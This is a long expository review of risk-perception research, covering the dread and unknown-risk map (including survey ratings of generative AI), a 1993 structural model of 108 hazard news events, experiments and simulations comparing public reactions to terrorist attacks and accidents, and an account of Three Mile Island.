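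The nine scales still explained about 82% of the differences in how risky people judged the items to be. The figure rose to 91% when Hussain and colleagues added a model built from free associations, the words that come to people's minds when they hear a cue word. People's associations with a hazard therefore contain information about perceived risk that the scales miss. Some of that information might also help to predict signal value, but the study didn't ask about single accidents.

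Research on individual hazards has also had trouble reproducing the two dimensions. *Public health crisis as a stress test* examined Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Ratings of catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences consistently grouped together, as did ratings of how well scientists and the public understood the risk. But for half of the topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third group. This complicates the theory of signals, which gives a central role to the belief that nobody is in control, because two hazards with the same score for dread risk could differ in how controllable they seem.

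*Credible Threat*, a study of attitudes to pandemic coronavirus and climate change, found that people's ratings of dread grouped together with their moral judgements. For climate change, even their answers about how well they knew the risk fell into the same group. The researchers found no clear structure in the remaining answers.

Such results don't refute Slovic's original map, because the map shows how the average ratings of many hazards differ, while an analysis of one hazard shows how people differ in their views of it. People can dread nuclear power more than cycling on average even if their answers about nuclear power don't divide into dread and unknown. The Basel ratings challenge the map more directly because they also compare hazards.

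### Where AI falls on the map

AI was not among the hazards that made the map famous, but researchers have since measured its place on the same two dimensions. In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology. The workers rated generative AI and six other digital hazards for overall risk, then answered five questions about dread risk and four about unknown risk. All the scales ran from 1 to 7:

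| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |

Generative AI scored much higher than anything else on unknown risk. Its dread risk score was in the middle of the list and only a little above the midpoint of the scale, although Carbone and colleagues describe it as high on both. Even this moderate score may partly reflect how widely people use AI, because one of the five questions behind it asked whether few or many people were exposed. Several older studies had found exposure to be a separate dimension.

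Carbone and colleagues also sorted the workers into four groups by their patterns of answers. Generative AI scored highest for unknown risk in every group, including the one whose members rated their own knowledge of cybersecurity highest, so knowing about older digital threats apparently didn't make AI seem familiar.

The workers nevertheless considered generative AI less risky than everything except browsing the internet. Those who found it more unfamiliar didn't judge it riskier. The correlation between unfamiliarity and overall risk was −0.05, compared with 0.47 between dread risk and overall risk. These correlations are based on differences between people's views of one technology, so they can't be compared directly with the 1984 correlations, which were based on differences between 30 hazards.

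If people think a technology is only moderately risky but don't feel they understand it, an incident involving it may well have high signal value, because their estimate of the risk has room to rise. They would learn almost nothing from one more phishing email.

The 1984 results allow a rough prediction. Each hazard's scores for dread and unknown risk are converted to standard deviations from the average of the seven, multiplied by the 1984 correlations of 0.58 and 0.71 respectively, and added together. Generative AI gets 1.6, identity theft 0.6 and phishing −1.0. An AI accident should therefore be the most informative of the seven, almost entirely because of AI's score for unknown risk. The weights come from American research done four decades earlier on a different list of hazards, so the order is more believable than the numbers.

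The survey compared AI with other digital hazards and left out nuclear power, chemicals and the other hazards on the classic map, so it can't show whether a small AI accident would be as ominous as a small reactor accident. All the participants were Italians who used digital tools in their jobs. An IT company funded the research and employed one of the researchers, though it had no role in the design or analysis.

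The questionnaire defined generative AI as technology that produces images, text and videos, and gave ChatGPT and similar products as examples. People who have a chatbot in mind may answer differently from people who are thinking of an autonomous weapon or an AI system that can break into computers.

A much broader survey suggests that the differences between uses of AI are large. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts on AI about 71 short scenarios, ranging from AI that creates many jobs to AI that considers humans a threat. Each person rated 15 scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

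The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged a scenario's overall value. The two groups had similar views of AI that diagnoses diseases and of AI used by criminals, but they disagreed about AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions. A map of hazards that plots "AI" as a single point doesn't show these differences. The public might learn much more from a courtroom accident involving AI than from an AI crime of a kind it already expected.

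Brauner and colleagues didn't measure dread risk or unknown risk, so their scenarios can't be placed on the map. Neither their survey nor the Italian one asked people how much of a warning one small accident would be, the question the 78 students answered. The gap seems to extend beyond these two surveys. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found that researchers had concentrated on health, consumer behaviour and finance, and had done little systematic work on how people form their views of AI risk.

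## A statistical model of 108 hazard events

The 1984 ratings suggest which accidents people find ominous. The social amplification framework adds that an ominous event provokes the public, and that the public's response has political and economic consequences. Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk*, tested this chain on real events from the news. Four of the six researchers had helped create the framework.

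### From news stories to scores

Burns and colleagues chose 108 events from the index of *The New York Times*, almost all of them in North America between 1976 and 1987. The events came in roughly equal numbers from several classes of hazard, including vaccines, long-lasting pollution, plane crashes and radiation. Some were accidents, while others were only reports of danger, such as a survey suggesting that radon gas was contaminating homes in three states.

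The scores came from four sources:

| What the researchers wanted to know | Who or what supplied the scores | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | A physicist, a chemist and a geographer, who had to agree | People exposed, area affected, casualties, property damage |
| Media coverage | A news database | Number of follow-up stories, length of coverage, days until half the stories had appeared |
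| Signal value and public response | Students at the University of Oregon | Future risk, perceived managerial incompetence, worry, willingness to act |
| Societal impact | Twelve professionals from risk analysis, journalism, law and politics | Political attention, economic effects |

Burns and colleagues combined the number of people exposed and the area affected into one variable, "event scale", and kept it separate from casualties. Radon scored the maximum of 9 for exposure, although most people who breathe it would never become ill.

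The students read only a line or so about each event, without names or unnecessary details. For example, a story about a boy in Pennsylvania became "Child suffers brain damage from routine vaccination." For each scale, the researchers averaged the students' answers to get one score per event.

### Two new questions

In the 1984 study, students judged directly how far a small accident would serve as a warning. Burns and colleagues instead used two questions to measure what they called "risk signal":

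- **Future risk:** how far other people are "at risk of experiencing harm from future events of this kind".
- **Perceived managerial incompetence:** how far the event implies that the people in charge are managing risks of this type properly, with a high score for bad management.

The first question measures how large people think a risk is, not whether the event changed their minds about it, so it doesn't quite measure signal value. Someone could reasonably answer that other people are at great risk from future car crashes, yet have learned nothing from the latest one. The second question comes closer because it is about what the event implies, but a student with a low opinion of chemical companies might still give a bad score to any story about one.

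The answers to the two questions were only weakly correlated across the 108 events (0.31), sharing about 10% of their variation. A hazard can look badly managed without seeming especially likely to hurt people again, and vice versa. Burns and colleagues therefore treated the two separately in the model.

### How the model works

In a structural model, researchers draw arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects. A computer estimates the strength of each arrow, called a path coefficient, so that the diagram reproduces the correlations in the data as closely as possible. For example, the coefficient from media coverage to societal impact was 0.32. If two events are alike in the other causes of impact, but one is a standard deviation higher on coverage, the model predicts that it will be 0.32 standard deviations higher on impact.

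When one thing affects another through a third, the coefficients along the route are multiplied. When there are several routes, the products are added. Burns and colleagues worked out the total effect of event scale on societal impact like this:

(0.35)(0.32) + (0.44)(0.50) + (0.66)(0.24)(0.50) = 0.41

Each product is one route:

| Route | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Larger events get more coverage, and coverage adds to the impact | 0.35 × 0.32 | 0.11 |
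| Larger events provoke more public response, and the response adds to the impact | 0.44 × 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Larger events make future risk seem greater, which provokes more response, which adds to the impact | 0.66 × 0.24 × 0.50 | 0.08 |

The model has no direct path from an event's scale to its impact, so in it a large event has consequences only because the media and the public react. About a fifth of the total effect of scale on impact runs through future risk. Even that share may partly reflect wording, because an event that exposes a whole state to danger almost automatically puts "other people" at risk.

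The model explained 62% of the variation between events in societal impact, 71% in public response, 53% in future risk and about 45% in media coverage.

### Deaths and the public response

Burns and colleagues initially included a direct link from casualties to public response in their model, but removed it because it was too weak to be statistically significant. Across the events, casualties also had little correlation with how much the students worried (−0.04) or with future risk (−0.10). Similarly, the women who rated ten invented accidents in the 1984 research did not worry more when more people died.

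When the students read that a van and a pickup truck had collided, killing five people, their average willingness to do something about the risk was 1.15, close to the bottom of the range. A dam collapse that killed 14 people and devastated half a million acres ranked in the lowest 5% of events for future risk. Leaking chemicals at waste sites around a harbour ranked among the highest, though the story mentioned no deaths.

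But the 108 events weren't a very good test of whether large death tolls matter. The casualty scale ran from 1 to 9, and the average score was only 1.71. No event scored above 6, and a plane crash that killed 137 people scored 4. Most of the events must have had few casualties or none, and it's hard to detect the effect of something that hardly varies. The result is better evidence about the difference between no deaths and a few than between a few and thousands.

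Burns and colleagues suggest that people judge their own risk more by an event's scale than by its casualties. Their example is the Tylenol poisonings, which harmed few people but seemed to expose a great many. This explanation fits the results, though the students didn't say why they answered as they did.

### A recall and a pesticide

Two of the stories were about contaminated food. In one, a manufacturer announced a voluntary recall of candy bars after tests found salmonella in several batches. In the other, flour, pancake mixes and other common foods turned out to contain high levels of ethylene dibromide, a cancer-causing fumigant. The recall scored 2.96 on perceived managerial incompetence, and the pesticide contamination scored 6.60. Scores across all the events ranged from 1.84 to 7.24.

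Both hazards were serious, but the students also learned from the recall that somebody had been testing the product and had acted on the result. By Bayes' rule, the recall should lower confidence in the candy bars but raise confidence in the system for catching bad ones. The pesticide story mentioned no one who had caught the problem early or was doing anything about it.

The contrast illustrates how competent handling can lower signal value, but it can't show how much of the gap was due to the handling, because the stories also differed in the kind of poison and how many foods it had reached. A cleaner comparison would describe the same contamination twice, once with a prompt recall and once without.

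As a rough estimate for the events as a whole, an event one standard deviation higher on perceived incompetence should have an impact 0.23 standard deviations higher. Most of this (0.42 × 0.50 = 0.21) comes from a direct link between incompetence and public response. The indirect route, in which incompetence makes future risk seem greater and that perceived risk provokes a response, adds only 0.18 × 0.24 × 0.50 = 0.02.

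This fits poorly with the idea that incompetence matters because of what it signals. If people responded to bad management because they expected more accidents, the route through future risk should be the larger one. Perhaps the question about future risk was too crude to measure that expectation. Or perhaps people who read about negligence are angry and want someone held responsible, whether or not they expect it to happen again. The model can't distinguish between these explanations, so anyone who uses perceived incompetence to measure signal value may be partly measuring blame.

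### A second sample

Burns and colleagues repeated the study about seven months later with new students and twelve new panellists. The general structure survived, but many of the numbers moved. The direct path from event scale to public response fell from 0.44 to 0.13, while the path from perceived incompetence rose from 0.42 to 0.60. Applying the same arithmetic to all the published paths gives these total effects on societal impact:

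| Cause | First sample | Second sample | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public response | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Event scale | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Media coverage | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Property damage | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Perceived managerial incompetence | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Casualties | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Future risk | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Public response ranks first in every column, but the order of the other factors is much less certain. Burns and colleagues emphasise that perceived incompetence affected impact more than casualties did. This is true of the first sample and of the two combined, but in the second sample the two effects are level. When the researchers also estimated the model with partial least squares, a method that makes fewer assumptions about the data, casualties had the larger effect in both samples, at 0.32 against 0.21 in the first and 0.43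 against 0.24 in the second.

So whether bad management matters more than deaths depends on which estimates one prefers. It is safer to conclude that the two affect impact in different ways. Perceived incompetence does so through the public's reaction. Casualties do so through news coverage and perhaps also directly, for instance because deaths lead to inquiries and lawsuits even when most people take little notice.

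The study has other weaknesses, several of which Burns and colleagues point out. They didn't choose the events at random, so the coefficients describe these 108 events better than they describe hazards in general. The "public response" was what students said they would do after reading a sentence, and saying you would write to an official is easier than doing it. It also included a rating of worry, which is close to what signal value is supposed to explain. Students rated both signal and response, so any general tendency to find a story upsetting would have raised both ratings.

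Societal impact was also rated by panellists, not calculated from lost sales or new regulations. The panellists may have remembered which events had been big news and assumed that those had large effects. If so, the link between coverage and impact would partly reflect the panel's memory of the coverage.

The data also can't confirm the direction of the model's arrows, which the researchers chose. A student might first decide that a story is outrageous and only then conclude that the managers must be incompetent, which would produce the same correlations.

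The study still has a great advantage over the 1984 ratings, because different people judged the impact and the signal, which reduces the risk of a circular explanation. But it doesn't account for attacks. No variable records whether someone meant to cause the harm, and ratings of how well managers are doing their job are little help in predicting what an enemy will do next.

### Does coverage follow severity?

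Burns and colleagues couldn't test whether news coverage changes how people see a risk. Their students read equally short summaries of every event, whether it had received no follow-up stories or hundreds, so differences in coverage had little chance to affect their answers. In real life, heavy coverage may alarm people, who then put pressure on politicians. The researchers thought that, because they had missed this indirect effect, they had probably overstated the direct effect of coverage on impact.

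Research on genetically modified food provides some evidence about the missing route. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* recounts that Frewer, Miles and Marsh found people thought the food was riskier when media attention increased. This effect seemed to fade as the attention did, but people's view of the food's benefits stayed lower for at least a year. Kasperson and colleagues noted in their 2022 review, however, that researchers still put more effort into measuring coverage than into working out how it changes perceptions.

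The evidence from these events is mostly against the common suspicion that journalists inflate minor dangers. Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992), in another article called *The Social Amplification of Risk*, analysed 128 hazard events and found that the volume of press coverage was roughly proportional to the physical consequences. They also found that exposure affected perceptions of risk more than deaths and injuries did, much as the later model suggests.

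Freudenburg, Coleman and colleagues (1996), in *Media Coverage of Hazard Events*, found that emotional content did not explain how much coverage each of the same 128 events received. The only significant predictors were objective facts such as the number of casualties and amount of damage. According to the news report *Media underplay technology hazards*, this surprised the researchers so much that they went back to the full stories, headlines and pictures. They found that the full stories were on balance *less* emotional than bare summaries of the facts, even for nuclear and toxic incidents.

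These studies agree, but because they share a set of events, they are weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The set also came from newspapers, so it excludes any danger that no editor thought worth a story. The results therefore show how journalists treat events they have already decided to report.

Studies that start from the hazards themselves find a different pattern. Singer and Endreny's *Reporting on Risk* found essentially no relationship between hazards as topics of news stories and hazards as causes of death. Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy* describes a similar bias in research on natural disasters, where American television networks covered 30% of earthquakes and volcanic events but only 3% of food shortages, which kill more people per incident. Both findings are compatible with Freudenburg's, because a worse plane crash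 will get more space than other crashes in the paper, while a slow and familiar cause of death may get none.

*Media amplification under the floodlight*, a more recent study with a much larger sample, examines 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021. It identifies 14 "signal events", including the Columbia space shuttle disaster and the Fukushima meltdowns. These 14 events account for only about 3% of the articles. The study uses the term more narrowly, to mean an unusual burst of coverage within a category of news, which doesn't by itself show that readers changed their beliefs. The 2009 swine flu outbreak killed far more people than the shuttle disaster but didn't qualify. However, it had to stand out among health stories, which were much more common than technology stories.

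Freudenburg and colleagues also looked at how reporters use official sources. Their data gave the most support to "keynoting", in which established figures get the chance to put the facts in perspective. As a result, the authorities seemed to be acting more responsibly in full stories than they did from the facts alone. The Oregon students judged the managers' competence from only a line or so of facts. People who read the whole story may have thought better of the managers and found the event less ominous.

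## Experiments and simulations comparing attacks with accidents

The model of 108 hazard events had no variable for intent, so it can't show whether people respond differently when someone causes harm on purpose. Real attacks and accidents are hard to compare because they usually differ in place, method and death toll as well as intent. Researchers have therefore used fictional disasters, changing the cause while keeping other details the same.

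### The theme-park survey

William Burns and Paul Slovic, who had both worked on the 108 events, asked students to imagine a disaster at a local theme park. They published the survey in *Predicting and Modelling Public Response to a Terrorist Strike* (2010). According to Rosoff and John (2009), in *Risk Perception*, 121 business undergraduates took part, and each read 16 short stories. The stories varied in four ways:

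- Terrorists were responsible, or they were not.
- The harm came from an explosion or from an infectious disease.
- The terrorists wanted prisoners released or wanted only to spread fear. In the other stories, the event was either a crime or unintentional.
- The victims were government officials or tourists.

Burns and Slovic also divided the students into six groups of about 20. The number of casualties in the stories (0, 15 or 495) differed between groups. The terrorism stories also differed in whether the terrorists killed themselves, and the other stories in whether someone had been negligent.

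*Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human rights* (Slovic, 2016) reproduces some of the stories and questions. In one story, a bomb kills at least 495 people in a crowd of tourists, and an international terrorist group promises to strike fear into all Americans. Students rated from 1 to 9 how much at risk they would feel after learning of the event. They also said how many public places they would avoid until it was resolved, from none to almost all, including their own workplace.

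Terrorism and the choice between explosion and disease made the most difference to the answers. Suicide or negligence came next, followed by motive and the type of victim. The number of casualties made little difference once Burns and Slovic had accounted for everything else. Slovic calls the survey a pilot study and gives the direction of the main differences but not their size:

| Measure | Terrorism compared with other causes | Anthrax attack compared with bomb attack |
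|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Higher | Higher |
| Avoidance of public places | More | More |
| Belief that one could protect oneself | Lower | Lower |
| Trust in first responders | Lower | Lower |
| Trust in government officials | Higher | Lower |

The result for casualties is weaker than it looks. Every student read about both terrorism and other causes and could compare the two, but each saw the same number of casualties in every story. Someone who reads 16 stories with 15 casualties each has no reason to think about whether 15 is a lot. The comparison between 0 and 495 casualties also had only about 40 students in each group, and a test of that size will usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.44 standard deviations.

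The survey also doesn't strictly compare attacks with accidents, because half of the stories without terrorists described deliberate crimes. If intent were all that mattered, these crimes should have alarmed students about as much as terrorism did, and motive should have ranked higher than it did. Perhaps students reacted more to the kind of enemy. A terrorist group that promises to frighten all Americans strongly implies that it will attack again, which an ordinary criminal may not do. But "motive" combined the difference between a crime and an accident with the difference between two terrorist demands. If the demands hardly mattered, combining the two could have hidden a larger effect of crime.

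The answers about trust suggest that, after an attack, people still trust at least some of those who are supposed to protect them. Trust in officials was higher after an attack than after a chemical leak, perhaps because the public may blame the authorities for allowing a leak but shares a common enemy with them after an attack. Trust may not be higher if the attack looks hard to control, since students trusted officials less after anthrax than after a bomb.

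### A simulated city

The students gave each story a single set of answers, so the survey couldn't show how long fear would last. Burns and Slovic (2008), in *The Diffusion of Fear*, used its results to help build a computer simulation of a city with one million adults. A disaster at the theme park endangers 1,000 people and kills 500 of them. The simulation then runs for six months:

1. The authorities start an investigation. Television coverage rises and falls with it.
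2. Coverage makes people aware of the event. Their perceived risk moves towards a level set by how intense the investigation seems.
3. News and conversation turn unconcerned people into concerned ones, and concerned people into fearful ones.
4. Community groups reassure people, with the aim of reducing the number who are fearful to 100,000, or 10% of the city.

Burns and Slovic ran the simulation for two attacks and one accident:

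| Event | Signal | Length of investigation | Fearful after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax attack | 1 | 60 days | 44% |
| Bomb attack | 0.8 | 30 days | 24% |
| Accidental propane tank explosion | 0.3 | 10 days | 20% |

The difference in signal is an input to the model. Burns and Slovic chose the three scores using the survey and conversations with first responders. They gave the accident a low score because people know propane tanks well and firefighters are good at dealing with them.

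Signal also has much more weight than deaths. The model increases the daily effort put into the investigation according to this formula:

(0.1 × casualties + 0.85 × signal + 0.05 × fear) × (unused resources ÷ delay)

Casualties, signal and fear each run from 0 to 1, and casualties reach their maximum at 100 deaths. Before fear is added, the first bracket is 0.85 for an anthrax attack that kills nobody and 0.355 (0.1 + 0.85 × 0.3) for a propane explosion that kills 500 people. Burns and Slovic wanted the model to allow a harmless threat to have larger consequences than a deadly accident, so the model isn't independent evidence that this happens.

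Another assumption explains why perceived risk rises quickly in the simulation and falls slowly. When the investigation seems 50 points more intense than people's current perception of risk, on a 100-point scale, perceptions adjust with a delay of an eighth of a day, compared with seven days when it seems 50 points less intense. This difference may be realistic, but the researchers again chose it beforehand.

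In the simulation, the bomb has more than twice the accident's signal and an investigation three times as long, but two months later the share of the city that is afraid is only four percentage points higher after the bomb than after the accident. The gap is much wider early on. Fear of the bomb and fear of anthrax peak at about the same level, with more than 85% of the city afraid, but fear of the bomb then falls faster.

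### How long the cause stays unresolved

Burns and Slovic attribute the longer fear after anthrax largely to the longer investigation. Their published equations make it possible to separate this from the effect of signal, by giving each event each of the three investigation lengths. The length controls how quickly the investigation winds down. These are approximate levels of investigation after two months, as a percentage of the maximum:

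| Event and signal | 10-day investigation | 30-day investigation | 60-day investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propane accident (0.3) | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| Bomb attack (0.8) | 8% | 28% | 50% |
| Anthrax attack (1) | 9% | 31% | 52% |

The bottom right figure matches the 52% that Burns and Slovic report for their anthrax attack. Increasing the signal from 0.8 to 1 adds only two or three points, whether the investigation lasts 30 or 60 days, while doubling the length of the bomb investigation adds 22. A propane accident with a 60-day investigation would still be at 40% after two months, compared with 28% for the bomb with its original 30-day investigation. Since perceived risk follows the investigation in this model, an accident that nobody can explain could cause more lasting fear than an attack that the police solve quickly.

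The speed of reassurance matters even more. Burns and Slovic assumed a three-day delay before community groups could calm people. Two months after the anthrax attack, 20% of the city was fearful if the delay was cut to one day, and 62% if it was extended to five. That 42-point difference is larger than the 24-point difference between the anthrax attack and the propane accident. With a one-day delay, the anthrax attack left no more people afraid than the accident did with a three-day delay.

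These comparisons show how the model behaves, and real people may behave differently. In the model, a busy investigation raises fear, though many people would presumably worry more if the authorities did nothing. Taken literally, the model implies that officials could calm a city by closing the case early, whether or not they had found the cause. Burns and Slovic acknowledge that they based many of the model's relationships on their own judgement and left out trust in local leaders.

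Burns and Slovic's main check against real data was a national survey two months after the September 11 attacks, in which 21% of people were very afraid and 23% somewhat afraid. The total of 44% exactly matches the anthrax simulation. They note that the two figures may not measure fear in the same way. The events were also very different, so the exact match is probably a coincidence.

*Public Response* (Burns, 2009) compares how long several reactions took to fall by half. It was about 60 days for the simulated fear, 45 for the loss of passengers after the 2005 London bombings, and 90 for the drop in American air travel after September 11. But investors' fear also took about 65 days to halve after warnings of a financial meltdown in 2008, so recovery can be slow even without an attack.

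### Disasters with an unknown cause

In a later experiment, *Flu, Risks, and Videotape*, Rosoff, John and Prager (2012) showed 600 people in the Los Angeles and Washington areas a series of simulated local news reports covering 15 days of a flu outbreak. Depending on the version, the virus came from a terrorist attack, an accident in a medical laboratory or an unknown source, so the experiment directly tested the effect of an unresolved cause.

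As the outbreak grew, people considered the unknown release riskier than either an attack or an accident, and they were more likely to say they would avoid places or activities. A simple ranking of attacks above accidents doesn't explain this result. Neither does averaging the two possibilities, because that would put the estimated risk of an unexplained outbreak between the estimates for an attack and an accident.

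Not knowing where the virus came from must have added to viewers' alarm. If the authorities can't identify a virus's source, people may doubt that they can stop it. Viewers may also have imagined a third explanation that frightened them more, such as a new natural strain. In either case, officials might reduce alarm by confirming an attack, as long as people believe them.

The labels may overstate how clear the cause was to participants. In CREATE's *Flu Outbreak Script* (2009), from a University of Southern California centre for terrorism research, newsreaders mention "unconfirmed reports" that a terrorist cell engineered the virus. If the experiment used similar wording, participants in its terrorist version also had some doubt about the cause.

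Uncertainty also increased alarm in an experiment on a nuclear near miss. Cui, Rosoff and John (2018), in *Public Response to a Near‐Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario Varying in Causal Attributions*, gave 773 people a story in which a software failure, a terrorist cyberattack or an earthquake caused a reactor to lose coolant, but no serious accident followed. People perceived more risk when they didn't know whether radiation might still leak.

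They also perceived more risk when the cause came from outside the plant, as with an earthquake, than when it was a software failure. An earthquake has no motive, so comparing outside causes with inside ones isn't the same as comparing attacks with accidents. The result also fits poorly with the theory of signals, because a software failure should give people more reason to doubt the plant's managers, and the same software may run elsewhere. Perhaps people assumed that engineers could fix the software but couldn't prevent another earthquake.

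Surveys also support the idea that nobody can sound the "all clear" after an attack. In CREATE's *Understanding Terrorism Risk Perception And Improving Risk Communication*, people said closure was difficult because terrorist groups continue to plan and can wait for an opportunity. They found biological and radiological events more frightening than explosions, partly because they couldn't see the danger. This agrees with the theme-park survey.

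The method of attack can therefore confuse a comparison. Burns's *RDD Attack on Los Angeles* compares a radioactive "dirty bomb" that kills 180 people with an earthquake that kills 195. The tolls are too close to be the main reason for a different public response. But the bomb involves both radiation and terrorists, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them people are responding to. An accidental release of the same material would be a better comparison.

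### Other people's reactions and earlier expectations

Even when the attack stays the same, other details can change how risky it seems. Rosoff and John describe an experiment in which 120 students read about dirty bombs in Los Angeles. The versions differed in whether the public stayed calm or panicked, and in whether the government took no action or evacuated the area.

The researchers measured the effects with partial eta squared, which compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left unexplained. It runs from 0 to 1, and values above about 0.14 usually count as large:

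| Students' response | Effect of public reaction | Effect of government action |
|---|---|---|
| Personal risk | 0.31 | No detectable effect |
| Worry about safety | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Inclination to stay at home | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Other people's behaviour mattered much more than the government's, though every version involved a terrorist attack. The social amplification framework describes this kind of process. People in a real city may take a crowd's panic as evidence that the danger is serious, even if the crowd knows no more than they do.

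Expectations also affect how people react to an attack. Slovic reports an experiment in which some members of a national panel received a message before they learned of a simulated attack on an airliner. A sample message warned that terrorist attacks would probably happen occasionally, but said that the authorities had stopped many and were getting better at responding. People who received this kind of message were less afraid, avoided less, and had more confidence in the Department of Homeland Security. The effect lasted and extended to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which happened during the study.

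The warning could have worked by making an attack less surprising, as Bayes' rule suggests, but the message also praised the authorities and urged people not to let terrorists manipulate them. An experiment that separated the warning from the reassurance could show whether the warning itself lowered the attack's signal value.

Responses to an imagined attack may also exaggerate what people do after a real one. Baucum, John and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Risk Perception for Soft Target Terrorism*, surveyed Americans six times between June and November 2016 and analysed answers from the 496 who completed every survey. During the first survey, a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub. The shooting had a moderate effect on perceived risk, but not on fear or on precautions such as avoiding crowds.

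The questions may have missed some of the change because they asked about fear and precautions over the previous six months. Someone who became afraid in the past week might still say they had been worried "not very often". But the results also suggest that perceived risk and protective behaviour have different sources. Perceived risk depended mostly on people's earlier estimates of how likely an attack was, while their behaviour depended on how afraid they had been. An attack could therefore have signal value even if people don't take more precautions.

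### Why intended harm seems worse

People may react more strongly to an attack even if they don't expect another one. In a 2013 article, *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske found that people judged intended harm to be worse than identical unintended harm. They did so when estimating the damage in money, and even when they had an incentive to be accurate.

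*A Blame Bias Distorts Our Judgment* (Moyer, 2016) describes an experiment about a diverted river in which the true damage was $2,862. People who thought the diversion was accidental estimated the damage at $2,753 on average, or 4% too low, while those who thought it was deliberate estimated $5,120, or 79% too high.

Legal training doesn't seem to remove the difference. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and other people rated harmful acts from 1 to 9. The accidental and intentional stories covered the same range of harm, but all three groups rated the intentional harm as more severe, and the overall effect was very large (eta squared = 0.51). Judges and attorneys gave lower ratings than other people to accidental harm, apparently because of their experience, but not to intentional harm.

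These findings make the public response to attacks harder to interpret. The people in these studies were judging harm that had already happened, not the chance of more. If the public considers a bombing more serious than a gas explosion with the same number of victims, it may expect more bombings, or it may overestimate the damage from this one. Researchers can't tell which from ratings of seriousness alone.

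Ames and Fiske trace overestimates of intended harm to a desire to blame someone. Two years later, in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, they tried to measure this desire directly with methods adapted from animal research. One experiment recorded how much effort people put into blaming, how quickly they did it and how long they persisted. Ames and Fiske warn that a society that overestimates intended harm may spend more on preventing it than on preventing accidents or natural disasters that do more damage.

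Blame and expectation may still serve the same purpose. Ames and Fiske link people's response to intent with their need to predict and control what others do, and people have reason to watch someone who has done harm on purpose. Caruso, Waytz and Epley (2010), in *The intentional mind and the hot hand*, found that a streak of results seems more likely to continue when people see intention behind it. This suggests one way intent could raise people's estimate of the chance of another attack, though a streak takes several events, and the public often reacts after one.

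Rosoff and John also report some evidence that expectations matter more than the amount of harm. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, people's ratings of risk followed their estimates of how likely an event was more closely than their estimates of how many it would kill, for both terrorist and other events. Ratings followed the potential for disaster most closely, so people hadn't ignored how bad an event could be.

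### When one event carries both signals

An accident can involve people who knew about a danger and did nothing. Burns and Slovic gave their propane explosion a low signal but added that outrage might be extensive if someone had been negligent. Burns also listed negligence, as opposed to competence, among the factors likely to cause the greatest fear.

The theme-park survey can't show how much negligence adds to people's response to an accident, because its ranking combined negligence in the stories without terrorists with suicide in the stories with them. Someone might fear a suicide bomber because no punishment can deter them, and fear a negligent company because it has probably neglected other things. These reasons are different, so a combined score reveals little about either. Negligence may also make people want to blame someone. In the study of 108 events, most of the effect of perceived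 managerial incompetence on the public response didn't come from making future risk seem greater.

An attack can also reveal poor protection. In the nuclear near-miss experiment, a fail-safe system, an expert or chance could prevent the disaster. A cyberattack stopped only by luck should be worse news about the plant than one stopped by its safety system. But the main differences that Cui and colleagues report concern the cause of the incident and whether radiation might still leak, not what stopped it.

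In principle, the effects of two signals from one attack should multiply. Suppose people think that terrorists try to attack a site once a year and that the guards stop 90% of attempts, so they expect 0.1 successful attacks a year. An attack then convinces them that there will be three attempts a year, which raises the figure to 0.3. If they also learn that the attackers walked through an unlocked gate, they may decide that the guards stop only 70% of attempts. They would then expect 0.9 successful attacks a year, nine times the original number.

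Arresting the attackers might bring the expected number of attempts back to one a year. People would still expect 0.3 successful attacks a year, three times as many as at the start, because the arrests wouldn't make each attempt less likely to succeed.

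## What happened after real accidents and product tampering

People who read about an invented disaster can only say what they would do. After a real one, researchers can count cancelled orders, empty seats and new regulations. But other things change at the same time, and researchers can't observe what would have happened without the accident.

### Three Mile Island and Ginna

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when pumps failed in the non-nuclear part of the plant and the reactor shut down automatically. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, and no instrument measured the water level over the core. The operators worried about having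 too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

The two million people around Three Mile Island received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem from the accident, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray, and studies found no detectable effect on anyone's health. The accident presumably alarmed people because it revealed that trained staff had misunderstood the state of their own reactor due to misleading instrument readings, and this could happen elsewhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its requirements for equipment, operator training and emergency planning at every American plant, and stationed at least two inspectors at each one. The industry set up an organisation to police itself. The NRC acknowledges that public fear and distrust increased.

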